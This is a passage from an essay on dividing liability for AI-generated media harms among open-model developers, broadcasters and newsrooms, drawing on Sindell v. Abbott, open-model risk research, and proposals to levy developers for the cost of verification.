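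Courts have divided liability by share in a related problem. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy couldn't tell which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let them claim damages from manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share.

Developers of downloadable models can fairly be judged on their decision to publish them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), propose asking how much risk a release adds beyond that from closed models and older tools. They doubt that open models add much to disinformation, because the hard part is reaching an audience. They find better evidence of added harm from sexual images made without consent. On that reasoning, it is fair to hold an open developer responsible for releasing a model that readily makes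 such images, but not for each misleading flood clip that someone makes with it.

Under this approach, each release lowers the standard for the next. Once ten models can clone a voice, the eleventh adds almost nothing, so its developer has little reason to be careful. Judging each release by its share, as in the drug case, would preserve some of that incentive.

### Careless broadcasters, and who pays for checking

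Placing duties on developers could give everyone else an excuse to do less. Susser and colleagues warn that legislators may treat watermarks as a quick fix, because marks cost little and let them look responsive while putting off harder questions. A station manager might similarly decide that preventing hijacking is now the AI companies' responsibility.

This is a reason to write the duties separately rather than drop them. One party's fault needn't reduce another's, just as a burglar's guilt doesn't excuse a security guard who left the door open. If a station aired a false alert through a factory password, it should not be excused because a developer failed to refuse the script. The station's bad password also shouldn't reduce the responsibility of a developer that cloned the mayor's voice without asking for consent.

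Checking suspicious media also costs money, and newsrooms, courts and the people depicted now pay most of it. Some advocates want developers to pay a share. Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS has long argued that responsibility should be shared along the whole chain, from the companies that build models to the platforms that distribute the results, rather than left to the people at the end. The argument resembles California's in the OpenAI suit, since in both cases a company earns money from an activity while other people pay to protect themselves from it.

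Developers can fairly reply that most synthetic media is harmless and that plenty of deception involves no AI. For example, a newsroom would still have to check a mislabelled photograph of last year's flood if AI had never existed. It would be fair to charge developers for the extra checking that AI has caused, but nobody has worked out how much that is.

If a fund billed developers for each fake that newsrooms traced to them, companies that marked their output would pay for far more of their fakes than companies that didn't. A levy on the number of images or minutes of audio a service produces, with a discount for marks that outside testers can detect, would avoid penalising the companies that cooperate. It would still miss downloaded models, whose output nobody can count.

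Voluntary funding is a poor substitute because the funder can withdraw it. Meta paid independent fact-checkers to review posts on its platforms from 2016, then announced in January 2025 that it was ending the programme in the United States. Newsrooms that had hired staff with that money had no say in the decision.
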